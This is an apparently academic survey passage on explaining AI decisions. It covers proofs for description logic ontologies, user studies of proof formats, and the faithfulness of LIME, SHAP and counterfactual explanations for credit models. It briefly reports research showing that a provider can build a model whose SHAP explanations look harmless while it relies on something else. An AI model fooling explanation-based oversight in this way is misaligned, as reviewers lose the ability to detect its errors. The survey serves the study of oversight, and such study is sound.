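> Cell cultures are material objects, and every material object contains an atom, so every cell culture contains an atom. Every cell culture also contains a cell and only cells, so it contains something that is both an atom and a cell. But every cell is a compound, and nothing is both an atom and a compound, so nothing is both an atom and a cell. Therefore, there are no cell cultures.

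No biologist would accept the second line of the proof, in which an atom is also a cell, but the problem is easy to miss in a list of the five original statements.

### Two ways to compute a proof

One way is to use the reasoner's own inferences. ELK, a fast reasoner, works with the EL family of description logics, which allow "and" and "some" but leave out "or" and "only". It applies a small, fixed set of rules, such as the one that takes "every A is a B" and "every B is a C" to "every A is a C". ELK can hand over all the rule applications that bear on a conclusion. These usually contain several routes to it, so another program has to choose one. Alrabbaa, Baader and colleagues (2021), in *Finding Good Proofs for Description Logic Entailments Using Recursive Quality Measures*, do this with a relative of Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds shortest routes on a map:

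1. Give each statement in the ontology a one-line proof, namely itself.
2. Among the statements still waiting, take the one with the best proof.
3. Look at every recorded inference that uses it. If all the premises of an inference now have proofs, join these into a proof of its conclusion, and keep the result if it beats the best one so far.
4. Repeat until no statements are waiting, then output the proof of the target conclusion.

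The time needed to find the shortest proof grows only polynomially with the number of recorded inferences if a statement counts towards the proof's length every time it is used. If repeated statements count only once, the problem becomes much harder (NP-complete). Alrabbaa, Baader and colleagues (2020), in *Finding Small Proofs for Description Logic Entailments*, tried both ways of counting on 1,573 conclusions from real ontologies. The best proofs were always equivalent, so a builder can use the easier version.

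ELK cannot explain why there can be no A, because statement 2 needs "only". For richer logics like this one, the 2020 paper eliminates terms one at a time. Here is its example with everyday words in place of the letters:

> Every foal is a horse. Every horse has a mother that is a mare. Everything that has a mother is an animal. Therefore every foal is an animal.

The conclusion mentions only foals and animals, so the program must eliminate the other terms. To "forget" a term is to replace the statements with new ones that don't contain it but keep every consequence that doesn't mention it. Forgetting "mare" leaves "every horse has a mother". Forgetting "horse" then gives "every foal has a mother", and forgetting "has a mother" gives the conclusion. The program finds a justification for each new statement among the earlier ones, and these links make up the proof. Forgetting the terms in a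 different order can change the proof. If the program forgets "has a mother" first, it derives "every horse is an animal" directly, which makes the proof shorter but its first step bigger.

This method works with any suitable reasoner and forgetting tool because it uses only their outputs. However, forgetting sometimes fails, and the proof steps do not follow a fixed set of rules that a reader could learn. The proof also does not show how the reasoner reached its conclusion. This matters less than it would for a learned model, because each step is valid and someone repairing an ontology mainly needs to know why the conclusion follows.

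### Size, depth and difficulty

The Dresden group measures proofs in several ways. Two of the measures have simple recursive definitions, in which a leaf has size 1 and depth 0:

> size = 1 + the sum of the sizes of the proofs of the premises
> depth = 1 + the largest depth among the proofs of the premises

A third measure, cutwidth, is the largest number of statements that a reader must keep in mind at once when reading the proof as a list in the best possible order. For the example with A, r, B and C, the definitions give these values:

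| | Justification as a single step | Proof with the intermediate step |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 4 | 5 |
| Depth | 1 | 2 |
| Cutwidth | 3 | 2 |

The extra step makes the proof longer and deeper but leaves less to remember at once. Each step also has a difficulty score, which depends on factors such as how many logical operators and types of statement it involves.

These measures often conflict. *The Shape of EL Proofs* (Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2025) compares three calculi, or sets of inference rules, for the EL family, called ELK, TEXTBOOK and ENVELOPE, on the same 1,573 conclusions. ELK's rule for linking categories extends a chain by only one ontology statement at a time, whereas TEXTBOOK's can also join two derived results. Given a chain of eight statements, from "every A is a B" to "every H is an I", both calculi need seven steps to reach "every A is an I", but ELK's proof is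 seven levels deep and TEXTBOOK's can be only three.

The experiment showed the same pattern. TEXTBOOK's proofs were shallower than those of both rivals in 1,503 cases and deeper in only 8. ELK's proofs had easier steps on average than ENVELOPE's in 1,281 cases and were smaller in 1,025. Compared with TEXTBOOK's, they had easier steps on average in 1,062 cases and were smaller in 584. ELK's proofs also required the reader to hold fewer statements in mind. ENVELOPE had no particular advantage. The differences in depth may partly reflect the software, which returned only one proof per conclusion and seemed to tend towards shallow ones.

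The paper recommends ELK for most explanations, which seems right for a reader who wants to read the whole proof. Someone looking for an error might do better with a shallow proof, because they can follow one suspicious branch and ignore the rest.

### Evee and Evonne

*On the Eve of True Explainability for OWL Ontologies* (Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2022) describes Evee, a software library that computes proofs, with plug-ins that display them in the ontology editor Protégé. Evee can minimize the size or depth of ELK's proofs and produce elimination proofs for richer logics. It shortens elimination proofs by merging steps when the merged step has no more premises than the one it replaces.

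For readers who want more detail, Evee can also log the inferences made inside LETHE, a forgetting tool. On 327 conclusions from biomedical ontologies, the proofs built from these inferences were on average 90% larger than the elimination proofs, but their average step was only 10% easier. They also took longer to compute, and the program ran out of time on 24 of them, compared with 2 of the elimination proofs.

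In interviews, ten regular users of description logics compared proofs in pairs. Six found an elimination proof easier than a detailed one, one found the detailed proof easier, and three saw no difference. In another pair, seven found the steps of a longer ELK proof easier than those of a compact elimination proof. But the users disagreed about whether a long proof with simple steps is easier overall than a short one with hard steps, and some preferred the short one because it gave a better overview. All ten agreed that minimizing the size of an ELK proof had improved it.

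Alrabbaa, Baader and colleagues (2022) present Evonne, a web application for exploring proofs. It can draw a proof as a tree or list the statements down the page. A third layout starts with the justification and the conclusion, joined by a single node, and the user pulls out intermediate steps from either end. Users can also hide branches and abbreviate long names.

Evonne can shorten a proof further if users list the terms they already know. It then treats any statement that uses only those terms as needing no explanation, and drops the steps that lead to it. The researchers tried this on 2,000 conclusions from SNOMED CT, using vocabularies for groups such as family doctors. The proof became smaller in 770 cases, and in 91 of these only the conclusion was left.

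This feature suits someone learning an ontology but is risky for someone checking one, who may know a term without knowing whether a statement about it is true. A surgeon would presumably list both finger amputation and hand amputation as familiar, and Evonne would then show the false conclusion without a proof. For oversight, it would be safer to hide only steps that somebody has checked.

### Four studies of how people read proofs

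A proof that is smaller or shallower by the measures above is not necessarily easier for people to understand. *In the Head of the Beholder* reports four studies of this question. The researchers expected different people to benefit from different formats. For example, they expected experienced logicians to do better with trees and beginners with text.

| Study | Participants | Comparison | Main result |
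|---|---|---|---|
| I | 16 students with some training in logic | Short or long proofs, as text or trees | Short proofs rated easier |
| II | 101 people online | None; tested whether a reasoning test predicts skill with proofs | It did |
| III | 173 people online | Text or trees, static or interactive | Trees ranked higher; no difference in scores |
| IV | 108 people online | Text or trees | No advantage for either |

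In Study I, each student worked through four proofs on video, one in each format, while thinking aloud. The topics were cell cultures, DNA, T-cells and the amputated finger. The researchers wrote the proofs by hand and produced the text versions by putting an English sentence for each statement into templates such as "From the facts that … and that …, it follows that …". The long versions spelled out everything. For example, the long text on cell cultures twice included the statement that whatever is both an atom and a cell is an atom and a cell.

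The students rated short proofs as easier than long ones, whether they were text or trees. When they ranked all four formats from 1 (easiest) to 4, the short tree had a median rank of 1.5, the short text and long tree each had 2, and the long text had 3.5. The only statistically reliable differences were between the long text and each of the short formats, so the short tree's lead over the short text may be chance. One student said that in a tree they could see where each thread came from and forget it until they needed it again. Another preferred words because the repetition helped to connect the pieces. Experience with logic made proofs seem easier in some analyses, but it did not change which format people found easier.

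Ratings measure how hard a proof felt, so the later studies added questions with right answers. Study II checked whether a 16-question test of general reasoning could be used to sort people by ability. Participants took this test and a set of logic questions, in random order. The logic questions asked which statements followed from others and which could fill a gap in a proof. Scores on the reasoning test explained 30% of the variation in scores on the logic questions.

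*In the Hand of the Beholder* (Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2021) describes Study III, the main comparison. Each participant saw four proofs about imaginary things, with sentences like "Every woal is munted only with luxis that are kakes". The interactive tree began with only the conclusion, and users opened the steps above it. The interactive text revealed one sentence at a time, and clicking on a sentence highlighted its premises. After each proof, participants answered three questions, such as what could correctly replace a given step or which parts of a summary were wrong.

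Neither trees nor interactivity improved participants' scores or affected how comprehensible they rated each proof straight after reading it. Participants favoured trees only in the final ranking, where they ranked both kinds of tree above static text, and the interactive tree above interactive text. These effects were very small and came mostly from people who had done well on the reasoning test.

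However, the questions were too hard. The average score was 2.36 out of 12, and even the stronger half averaged only 2.87. Scores this low can easily hide a real difference between formats. Study IV therefore used simpler proofs, replaced the nonsense words with letters, and showed each person only text or only trees, but the average was still only 2.30 out of 6. This time the reasoning test did not predict the scores, so the researchers could not compare ability groups as planned. They report no general advantage for either format. They also suspect that many of their paid online participants rushed, since several finished one of the longer surveys in under 15 minutes.

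The preference for short proofs therefore has some support, though from only 16 students. The studies give no good reason to think that people understand trees better than text, or text better than trees, but they are too weak to show that the two are equally good. None of the studies found the expected differences between groups, but they are also too weak to rule them out.

### Symbols, keywords and plain sentences

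The wording of each statement is a separate choice from the format of the proof. OWL, the standard language for ontologies on the web, has a Manchester syntax that replaces logical symbols with English keywords so that non-logicians can read it. In *The Efficacy of OWL and DL on User Understanding of Axioms*, Alharbi, Howse and colleagues tested whether this syntax is easier to understand than the symbols of description logic. They gave 30 novices the Manchester syntax and another 30 the symbols, and each group got a one-page guide to its notation. Each person answered six questions about mythical creatures. Each question listed 14 statements, such as "Korrigan SubClassOf Demon" or its symbolic equivalent, and nine English sentences. Three of the sentences restated a listed statement, three followed from two statements together, and three did not follow.

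The keywords did no better than the symbols, contrary to what the researchers expected. Both groups understood single statements about equally well, with 80% to 93% correct depending on the type of statement. On the twelve types of inference task, the symbols did better on two and the keywords on none. The larger difference was on statements about what a relation can apply to. For example, from "like Range Banshee" (anything that anyone likes is a banshee) and the fact that every banshee is a spirit, it follows that things like only spirits. Of the 30 people using symbols, 25 saw this, but only 13 of those using keywords did. Over all three tasks of this type, the success rate was 83% with symbols and 59% with keywords.

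Alharbi and colleagues suggest that some participants took "range" to mean the exact set of things that anyone likes, and so thought there could be only one range. Readers look up an unfamiliar symbol in the guide, but they may not look up a familiar word. This explanation is plausible but untested, and the study does not show that symbols are better in general.

Both groups got their explanations and answer options in ordinary sentences, so this result doesn't count against plain English either. *In the Head of the Beholder* cites an earlier experiment in which people understood controlled English significantly better than the Manchester syntax. The lesson is probably to avoid technical keywords that look like everyday words.

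### Choosing a format

For most builders, a short proof in plain sentences is a sensible default. It should leave out steps that only reorder words or repeat a premise, but keep those that combine "has some" with "has only", because many students in Study I struggled with such steps, at least in symbolic trees. The full proof can be one click away.

Since neither trees nor text produced better scores, designers can choose between them based on the proof and the screen. A tree makes it easier to see separate lines of argument, while text is fine for a proof of two or three steps. Letting users switch takes little extra work if the program generates both from the same proof.

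Templates are a good way to produce the sentences. They sound stiff, but they always word a given statement the same way, and a builder can check each template once. A language model would write more smoothly but could change the meaning. Long technical names also need attention, since several students in Study I found them hard to keep track of.

Interactivity did not help people understand the proofs in Study III, so it is hard to justify for small proofs. It is more useful when a proof is too large to fit on the screen.

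### Following a proof and finding the false premise

A reviewer who understands a proof can see that its conclusion follows from its premises, but can't tell from the proof whether the premises are true. MYCIN's rule displays have the same limitation.

But because each step is valid, a false conclusion must have at least one false premise directly above it. A reviewer can therefore start at the conclusion, move to a false premise, and repeat until they reach a statement that the ontology's authors wrote. In the cell culture example, this takes two moves. The conclusion that there are no cell cultures is false, and so is the statement above it, that every cell culture contains something that is both an atom and a cell. Directly above that is the false claim that a cell culture contains only cells, which ignores the atoms inside those cells. The search never takes more moves than the depth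 of the proof.

Each move requires the reviewer to know the subject well enough to judge which statement is false. Studies II to IV tested only whether people could follow the logic. Their statements used made-up words, so nobody could judge whether, for example, woals are munted only with luxis.

The researchers chose nonsense words because, with real ones in Study I, some participants noticed a premise they disagreed with and stopped attending to the proof. One training example stated that every vegetarian is a person, which is false if plant-eating animals count as vegetarians. This reaction was a distraction in a study of how people follow proofs, but it is close to the behaviour one wants for oversight, and participants noticed the premises without any help from the proof.

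A bare justification might therefore be enough when one of its statements is plainly false. Intermediate steps should help more when every premise looks reasonable on its own, as with the cell cultures. None of the four studies compared proofs with bare justifications. Alrabbaa and colleagues list this comparison as future work, and expect the choice between proofs and bare justifications to matter more than the choice between trees and text.

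Such a comparison would also have to record which statement people blame, because deleting the wrong one can seem to fix the error. If the false conclusion has only one justification, deleting any statement in that justification removes the conclusion, since every statement in it is necessary. For example, a reviewer who deletes "every material object contains an atom" will find that cell cultures are possible again, but the ontology will have lost a true statement and kept the false one.

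## How post-hoc explanations differ from the system's own reasoning

A reviewer can trace a false conclusion back through a proof because the proof consists of statements that people can read and dispute. A learned model, such as a neural network that scores loan applications, contains no such statements. Post-hoc methods therefore usually ignore its weights, vary the inputs and summarize how the output changes.

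The best-known post-hoc methods are LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations. *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (John-Mathews, 2021) includes a case that can illustrate all three. An applicant who owns a car and has worked for five years asks to borrow €1,500 over 26 months, and the bank's model rejects the application.

### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) builds a much simpler model that imitates the original one near a single case. Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*, divide the method into four steps:

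1. Split the input into features that a person can recognize. For a loan these are the fields on the form, and for a photograph they are patches of similar pixels.
2. Make many altered copies of the input, each of which keeps some features and replaces others, and run the model on every copy.
3. Give each copy a weight according to how close it is to the original, and fit a simple model, usually a linear one, to the outputs.
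4. Display the coefficients of the simple model as the importance of the features.

The standard version uses these formulas, where D is the distance between a copy and the original:

> weight = exp(−D² ÷ σ²)
> error to minimize = Σ weight × (original model's output − simple model's output)²

The developer chooses the kernel width, σ. If σ is small, only altered applications very similar to the original affect the explanation. For the refused applicant, LIME might give the loan's duration a large negative coefficient, meaning that longer loans tended to score worse among the altered applications.

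### SHAP

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) uses a game theory formula for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Here the features are the members, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for this applicant and its average output.

Start with the average output over all customers. Reveal that this loan runs for 26 months, and the expected output changes. Then reveal the car, and it changes again, until there is nothing left to reveal. The size of each change depends on what came before it, so SHAP averages over every possible order. For feature i out of n, the Shapley value is:

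> φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other features. The value v(S) is the model's average output when the features in S keep the applicant's values and the rest vary. The fraction with factorials is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before feature i.

The Shapley values for an output always add up to the difference between that output and the average output. According to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), they are the only attributions that combine this property with three others: equal scores for features that contribute equally, zero for features that never affect the output, and scores that add together when one model is the sum of two others. A model with 20 features has about a million sets of features to consider, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning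 through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that exact calculation is NP-hard in general, so SHAP usually estimates the values.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have produced a different output. Ideally it is the smallest such change:

> find the smallest v such that class(x + v) ≠ class(x)

John-Mathews's applicant could learn that the model would have accepted a loan of €3,000 to €4,000, or one shorter than 12 months. Anyone with access to the model can check such a claim by running the model on the changed application. Checking that no smaller change would have worked is harder. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, point out that practical programs search only near the original case and return an example with a different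 outcome that is not guaranteed to be the nearest.

### Three rules with the same attribution

Suppose a bank's program flags risky applications using only two warning signs, a missed payment and high debt. One applicant has both, and the baseline is an applicant with neither. The program might require both signs (an AND rule), require at least one (an OR rule), or add half a point for each (an additive score).

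| | Both signs | Missed payment only | High debt only | Neither | Shapley value of each sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AND rule** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| **OR rule** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| **Additive score** | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

With two features there are only two orders, so the Shapley value of the missed payment is half of its effect when it comes first plus half of its effect when it comes second:

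> AND: ½ × (0 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 0) = 0.5
> OR: ½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 0.5
> Additive: ½ × (0.5 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5

Now the reviewer discovers that the missed payment belonged to another customer with the same name. Without it, the output is 0 under the AND rule, so the reviewer should drop the flag. Under the OR rule the output is still 1, so the reviewer should keep it. Under the additive score the output is 0.5, so the reviewer should look up the cut-off. The SHAP chart is identical in all three cases and can't show which one applies. A rule trace can if it includes the rule's condition, "IF missed payment AND high debt", but not if it only lists the two facts.

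SHAP's values are correct here, but two numbers cannot show how the features combine. A developer could add a third number for the interaction, calculated as the output with both signs, minus the outputs with each one alone, plus the output with neither. This number is 1 for the AND rule, −1 for the OR rule and 0 for the additive score. Counterfactuals also distinguish AND from OR, since removing either sign reverses the AND rule's output, while reversing the OR rule's output requires removing both.

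LIME's coefficients depend on the kernel width, σ. If each of the four combinations counts once and σ is 1, the formulas above give each sign a coefficient of 0.73 under the AND rule and 0.27 under the OR rule. If σ is 5, the coefficients are nearly equal, at 0.51 and 0.49. A reviewer who sees 0.73 is unlikely to know which kernel width produced it.

### Misstating the model and misstating the world

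An attribution can also be wrong about the model, for instance by assigning importance to a feature that the model ignores. A rule trace like MYCIN's is more likely to fail by accurately showing a rule that is false.

Suppose the explanation for a refused loan attributes the refusal mainly to the applicant owning a car. If the explanation is a rule trace, the program does penalize car owners, and the reviewer can raise this with whoever maintains the rules. If it is a SHAP chart, either the model penalizes car owners or the chart is misleading, and the reviewer cannot tell which without testing the model.

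It is more dangerous when the chart shows sensible reasons but the model relies on something absurd, because nothing prompts the reviewer to look further. Günther and colleagues cite research showing that a dishonest provider can cause this deliberately by developing a model together with explanations that always look harmless.

### Evidence of unfaithful and unstable attributions

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give a very small example of a misleading SHAP score. Their model has two features and these outputs:

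| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The case to explain is the last row. When feature 1 is 1, the output is always 1, so feature 2 makes no difference. The average output over all four rows is 0.75. It is 1 when only feature 1 is fixed, 1.25 when only feature 2 is fixed, and 1 when both are. The SHAP scores are therefore:

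> Feature 1: ½ × (1 − 0.75) + ½ × (1 − 1.25) = 0
> Feature 2: ½ × (1.25 − 0.75) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 0.25

SHAP gives all the credit to feature 2, which has no effect on the output in this case. Feature 1 gets a score of zero because it raises the expected output when the features are added in one order and lowers it by the same amount in the other. The scores describe averages, and outputs are higher on average when feature 2 is 1. But most readers will take a score of zero to mean that a feature does not matter, even though changing feature 1 is the only way to change this output.

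Létoffé and colleagues propose correcting SHAP with a logical definition of an explanation as a minimal set of features whose values guarantee the output. Such a set resembles a justification in an ontology, but it contains feature values instead of statements. In their example, the set contains only feature 1. For the bank's program, it would contain both warning signs under the AND rule, but under the OR rule either sign alone would be enough.

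Another difficulty is how to fill in the features that SHAP has not yet revealed. The usual version varies them independently of the revealed ones, which can produce impossible customers, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of employment. Günther and colleagues show that someone could alter a model's SHAP scores by changing its behaviour on these impossible cases, without changing its output for any real customer. The alternative is to fill in only values that are realistic given the revealed ones. But *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* notes that this version no longer guarantees a zero score for features the model ignores, because they can receive credit for being correlated with features it uses. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) adds that some versions are sensitive to an arbitrary choice of baseline.

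The altered copies of a case that LIME generates may not represent the model's behaviour near that case, and a straight line may fit that behaviour badly. Knab and colleagues warn that because LIME generates the copies at random, running it again on the same case can give a noticeably different explanation.

*Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether irrelevant information can mislead post-hoc attribution methods. The researchers trained models on artificial data, then gave the test cases an extra feature that correlated with the output but that the models, by design, did not use. In one task, the model classified shapes, and the researchers put a bright pixel in the top left corner of every image from one class. Several methods then shifted their attributions from the shape to the pixel. The researchers' remedy, which checks each attribution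 by changing the feature slightly, reduced their measure of the problem by only 1.8% on average.

Attribution scores vary greatly in how well they match a model's real behaviour. *FairFRESH* (2026) describes a system that recommends food to households using separate components for taste, fairness, what is already in the pantry and other matters. The components' Shapley values had a correlation of 0.76 with the loss in performance when each component was missing. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) reports much weaker results for sparse-autoencoder features, which are patterns that researchers extract from a neural network's internal activity. When the experimenters changed 116 of these features directly, SHAP's scores had a correlation of only 0.26 to 0.28 with the size of the effects. The scores did not correlate significantly with the direction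 of the effects, so they were little help in telling whether a feature pushed the output up or down.

The food recommender is probably an easier case, because its designers built it from a few parts that they could remove cleanly. Even there, the fairness component's single score, a small positive Shapley value, did not show that adding the component to some combinations of the others made the recommendations worse.

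### When a local explanation is informative

Better software might fix some of these problems, but Günther and colleagues argue that there is a more basic limit. They ask whether an explanation gives us any information about a model beyond the output we have already seen. For example, "The model refused because its output was 'refuse'" is perfectly faithful but adds no information to the output itself.

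Their test begins with every model that could have produced the output, given what we already know about the type of model. It then keeps only those that would also have produced the same explanation. The explanation is informative if the remaining set is less complex:

> R(models matching the output and the explanation) < R(models matching the output)

R is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the models in a set can fit random labels. If R does not fall, the remaining models can still behave in almost any way on other cases.

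| Explanation | Not informative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient (how fast the output changes with each input, which LIME approximates) | Any smooth function | The gradient is limited in size and changes slowly |
| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth | The tree's depth has a known limit |
| Anchor (a rule that gives the same output for most cases it covers) | A decision tree of any depth, when the rule has exceptions | The rule has no exceptions, or the tree's depth has a known limit |
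| Counterfactual | A decision tree of any depth or any smooth function, when the example may not be the nearest | The example is certain to be the nearest, or the tree's depth has a known limit |

The result for SHAP is the most surprising, because SHAP takes so much of the model's behaviour into account. But its scores for one applicant depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one exact value with that applicant. A deep enough tree can give any outputs for the remaining inputs without changing those scores, as long as its average output stays the same.

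Günther and colleagues conclude that current local methods are hard to reconcile with the EU AI Act unless the developer also vouches that the model is simple or that the explanation stays stable for similar cases. This may be too strong, because developers often know a limit on their model's complexity, and then the explanations are informative. But the test only establishes whether an explanation gives any information, so one that passes may still give too little to be useful.

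Even a reviewer who wants to understand one decision, not reconstruct the model, judges a reason partly by whether it would apply to similar people. If a 26-month loan counts against this applicant, it should normally count against the next one too, and a SHAP score does not guarantee that. Exact anchors and nearest counterfactuals, the explanations that pass the test for every type of model, describe a whole region of cases. A rule with an explicit condition does too, since it applies to everyone who meets the condition, though in a system like MYCIN other rules may outweigh it.

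### What people learn from different explanations

John-Mathews compared explanations by asking 400 people in France to imagine that they were the refused applicant. A quarter received no explanation. Another quarter saw the full points table of a simple model, in which the application scored 201 points and needed more than 210. The other half saw an explanation of a neural network's decision, either a chart of Shapley values or the two counterfactuals about amount and duration. The two models were about equally accurate, and he chose a case for which both had the same post-hoc explanation.

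Participants rated how well they understood the algorithm, whether they could change their request to get the loan, and whether they could predict the algorithm's decision on another request. For each topic, they then answered two questions that had right answers.

| | No explanation | Points table | Shapley values | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Understanding:** rating (1–7) | 4.06 | 4.90 | 4.45 | 3.98 |
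| Correct answers (out of 2) | 1.06 | 1.36 | 1.52 | 1.16 |
| **Knowing what to change:** rating | 3.97 | 4.84 | 4.46 | 4.86 |
| Correct answers | 0.49 | 1.36 | 0.55 | 1.05 |
| **Predicting other cases:** rating | 3.93 | 5.02 | 4.31 | 4.36 |
| Correct answers | 0.78 | 1.22 | 0.80 | 0.56 |

The Shapley chart did best on understanding, but those questions asked whether a feature had counted for or against the applicant, which the colours of the bars showed. On the other two topics, people who saw the chart felt more capable than those with no explanation but did no better. Counterfactuals helped people know what to change, though less than the points table did, and made them worse at predicting other cases. John-Mathews suggests that the counterfactuals drew attention away from every feature except amount and duration.

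This is good evidence that how informed people feel can differ from how informed they are. It is weaker evidence about oversight, since the participants were applicants and nobody asked them whether the refusal was a mistake. The points table was also short enough to read in full, unlike a model with hundreds of features.

*Outcome-Explorer* (Hoque and Mueller, 2021) explained the same model in two ways, which avoided comparing different models. The model was a causal graph that predicted house prices or diabetes. Eighteen people with no training in machine learning used both an interactive picture of the graph and a set of SHAP charts. They had to reach a target, such as bringing a house price down from $35,000 to $25,000, with as few changes as possible.

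Some changes had no effect. For example, industry in the area influences the price through property tax, so once the user has fixed the tax, changing the amount of industry does nothing. Participants made an average of 5.68 such changes with SHAP and 3.00 with the graph, a reduction of 47%. The SHAP charts correctly showed that these variables had no importance, but people changed them anyway, in case they had an indirect effect or began to matter later. The graph showed why the variables had no effect by fading the links that no longer applied.

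However, the total number of changes did not differ significantly (12.74 with SHAP and 10.21 with the graph), nor did the time taken. Participants felt they understood the model better with the graph but did not trust it more. With only 18 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate improvement in overall performance.

*Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues, 2023) studied people with more technical training. Of these, 24 saw LIME explanations and 22 saw SHAP explanations of a neural network that sorted homes into three price classes. The researchers replaced the feature names with codes because people in a trial run had relied on what they already knew about crime rates and house prices instead of reading the explanations.

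Overall comprehension did not differ significantly between people who used LIME and people who used SHAP. But the average score of SHAP users fell from 8.18 to 5.55 on a case near the boundary between two classes. This is worrying because models tend to make more mistakes near such boundaries.

In another task, participants predicted the model's output for two homes it had misclassified. They were right in 15 of 44 attempts with SHAP and 20 of 48 with LIME, not much better than guessing among three classes. SHAP users often worked out the home's true class but not the model's mistake. The researchers then added explanations of other misclassified homes and of counterfactual examples, and the figures rose to 23 of 44 and 31 of 48. Practice may account for some of the gain, since the questions and test homes were the same. Still, showing reviewers a few typical mistakes takes little effort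 and seems worth trying.

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, come closest to testing oversight. They asked 288 people to accept or reject eight loan applications. One group had no help, and another saw the AI's recommendation with its confidence and general accuracy. Four more groups saw all of this plus one type of explanation: similar past applications, SHAP values, a rule, or counterfactuals. The AI was wrong about three of the eight loans.

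None of the explanations significantly improved the accuracy of people's decisions at the study's threshold of p < 0.01. Counterfactuals (p = 0.015) and SHAP values (p = 0.035) came closest, but direct comparisons found no significant differences between any of the groups. The claim in the paper's abstract that counterfactuals enhanced accuracy rests on later exploratory analyses and needs a new study to confirm it. People also found the counterfactuals harder to understand than the SHAP values.

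The figures for individual loans are more discouraging. Across all groups, participants rejected the AI's recommendation about 23% of the time when it was wrong and about 31% of the time when it was right. They were mostly responding to the displayed confidence. They accepted the recommendation 85% of the time on one loan where the AI was confident and wrong, but only 44% of the time on one where it was unsure and right. Eight loans are too few to give a general rate, but nothing here suggests that participants could tell right recommendations from wrong ones.

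The rules in this study should not count as evidence about knowledge-based systems, because they were neither the model's own rules nor an expert's. Cau and Spano generated them with Anchors, a post-hoc method that finds a condition under which the model nearly always gives the same output. Some participants complained that the rules came with no reasoning.

### Readable models or explained models

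If post-hoc explanations are this unreliable, one response is to stop using models that need them. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known argument for this in 2019. Günther and colleagues report that she called for an end to post-hoc explanations because they can be "misleading and often wrong". She also denies that readable models have to be less accurate. According to Hoque and Mueller, she attributes the apparent accuracy gap in many cases to too little work by developers on preparing the features.

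John-Mathews's two credit models, a points table and a neural network, were about equally accurate, which supports her point. He also cites a political version of the argument, that post-hoc explanations give companies an excuse to keep selling systems that nobody can hold to account.

An explanation can be simpler than a complex model without stating anything false, because it can leave things out. For example, an anchor with no exceptions covers only some cases but is right about all of them. This is a reply to the argument that a simpler explanation must disagree with the model somewhere, since a simple explanation that always agreed with the model could replace it.

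The stronger reply to Rudin is that for many tasks nobody can write the knowledge down. People recognize a face or a tumour without being able to list the rules they use, and John-Mathews accepts that a transparent model is not always possible for images. Hoque and Mueller also concede that causal models may not match the accuracy of more complex ones. Post-hoc methods work with any model, so a hospital does not have to give up a more accurate system to get some kind of explanation.

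Accuracy also matters for oversight, because a less accurate model gives reviewers more errors to catch. Suppose a complex model gets 5 decisions in 100 wrong and a readable one gets 8 wrong. If reviewers catch a tenth of the complex model's errors and half of the readable model's, 4.5 errors remain with the complex model and 4 with the readable one. If they catch only a quarter of the readable model's errors, 6 remain and the complex model is the better choice. The studies above do not show that reviewers catch many more errors when the model is readable, so the argument for readable models is weaker where they are much less accurate.

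Readability also has limits. Nobody can take in a decision tree with thousands of branches, and a short, clear rule may still be false. Some methods combine knowledge-based and post-hoc approaches. Trepan Reloaded, for example, uses expert knowledge, in the form of an ontology, to help explain a learned model.

Post-hoc methods are most useful when they reveal something nobody expected. In John-Mathews's counterfactual, a model rejects a loan of €1,500 but would approve one of more than €3,000 for the same person, which is a good reason to investigate the model. Similarly, a model for reading chest X-rays might learn to use a label that one hospital prints in the corner of its images. An expert writing rules would never have included the label, and the model's accuracy on that hospital's images would not reveal the problem, but LIME might highlight the corner.

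It might also highlight the corner by mistake, as with the bright pixel in Tan and colleagues' experiment. Someone can check by covering the label and running the model again. If the output changes, the model depends on the label. A post-hoc explanation is therefore most useful for suggesting what to test, but testing requires time and access to the model. A radiologist with a queue of patients usually has neither, so this work suits the developer before the system goes into use.

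For a task like credit scoring, where the inputs are a few fields with clear meanings, it makes sense to build a readable model first and switch to a complex one only if it is clearly more accurate on the bank's own data. If a complex model is needed, the screen should at least let reviewers change an input and see the new output. In the missed-payment example, the reviewer would then have seen at once whether to drop the flag, whichever rule the program was using.

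## Adding domain knowledge to explanations of learned models

When a bank does need a complex model, its developers can still add expert knowledge to the explanation. For example, they can use an ontology to choose what the explanation mentions, or build the model around concepts that experts use. This tends to make explanations easier to read, but it can also hide flaws, because the added knowledge describes how experts see the field, and the model may work quite differently.

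### How Trepan Reloaded builds a tree

Trepan, an algorithm from the 1990s, explains a neural network by building a decision tree that imitates it. Unlike LIME, it gives a global explanation. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Run the network on the training cases and label each one with the network's output, ignoring what really happened.
2. Wherever the tree might branch, generate extra cases that meet the conditions leading to that point, and run the network on them too. This way the lower branches do not run short of data.
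3. Split the cases on the feature with the highest information gain.
4. Continue with the branch that has the most room for improvement. Stop when nearly all the cases in each branch have the same output, or when the tree reaches a size limit.

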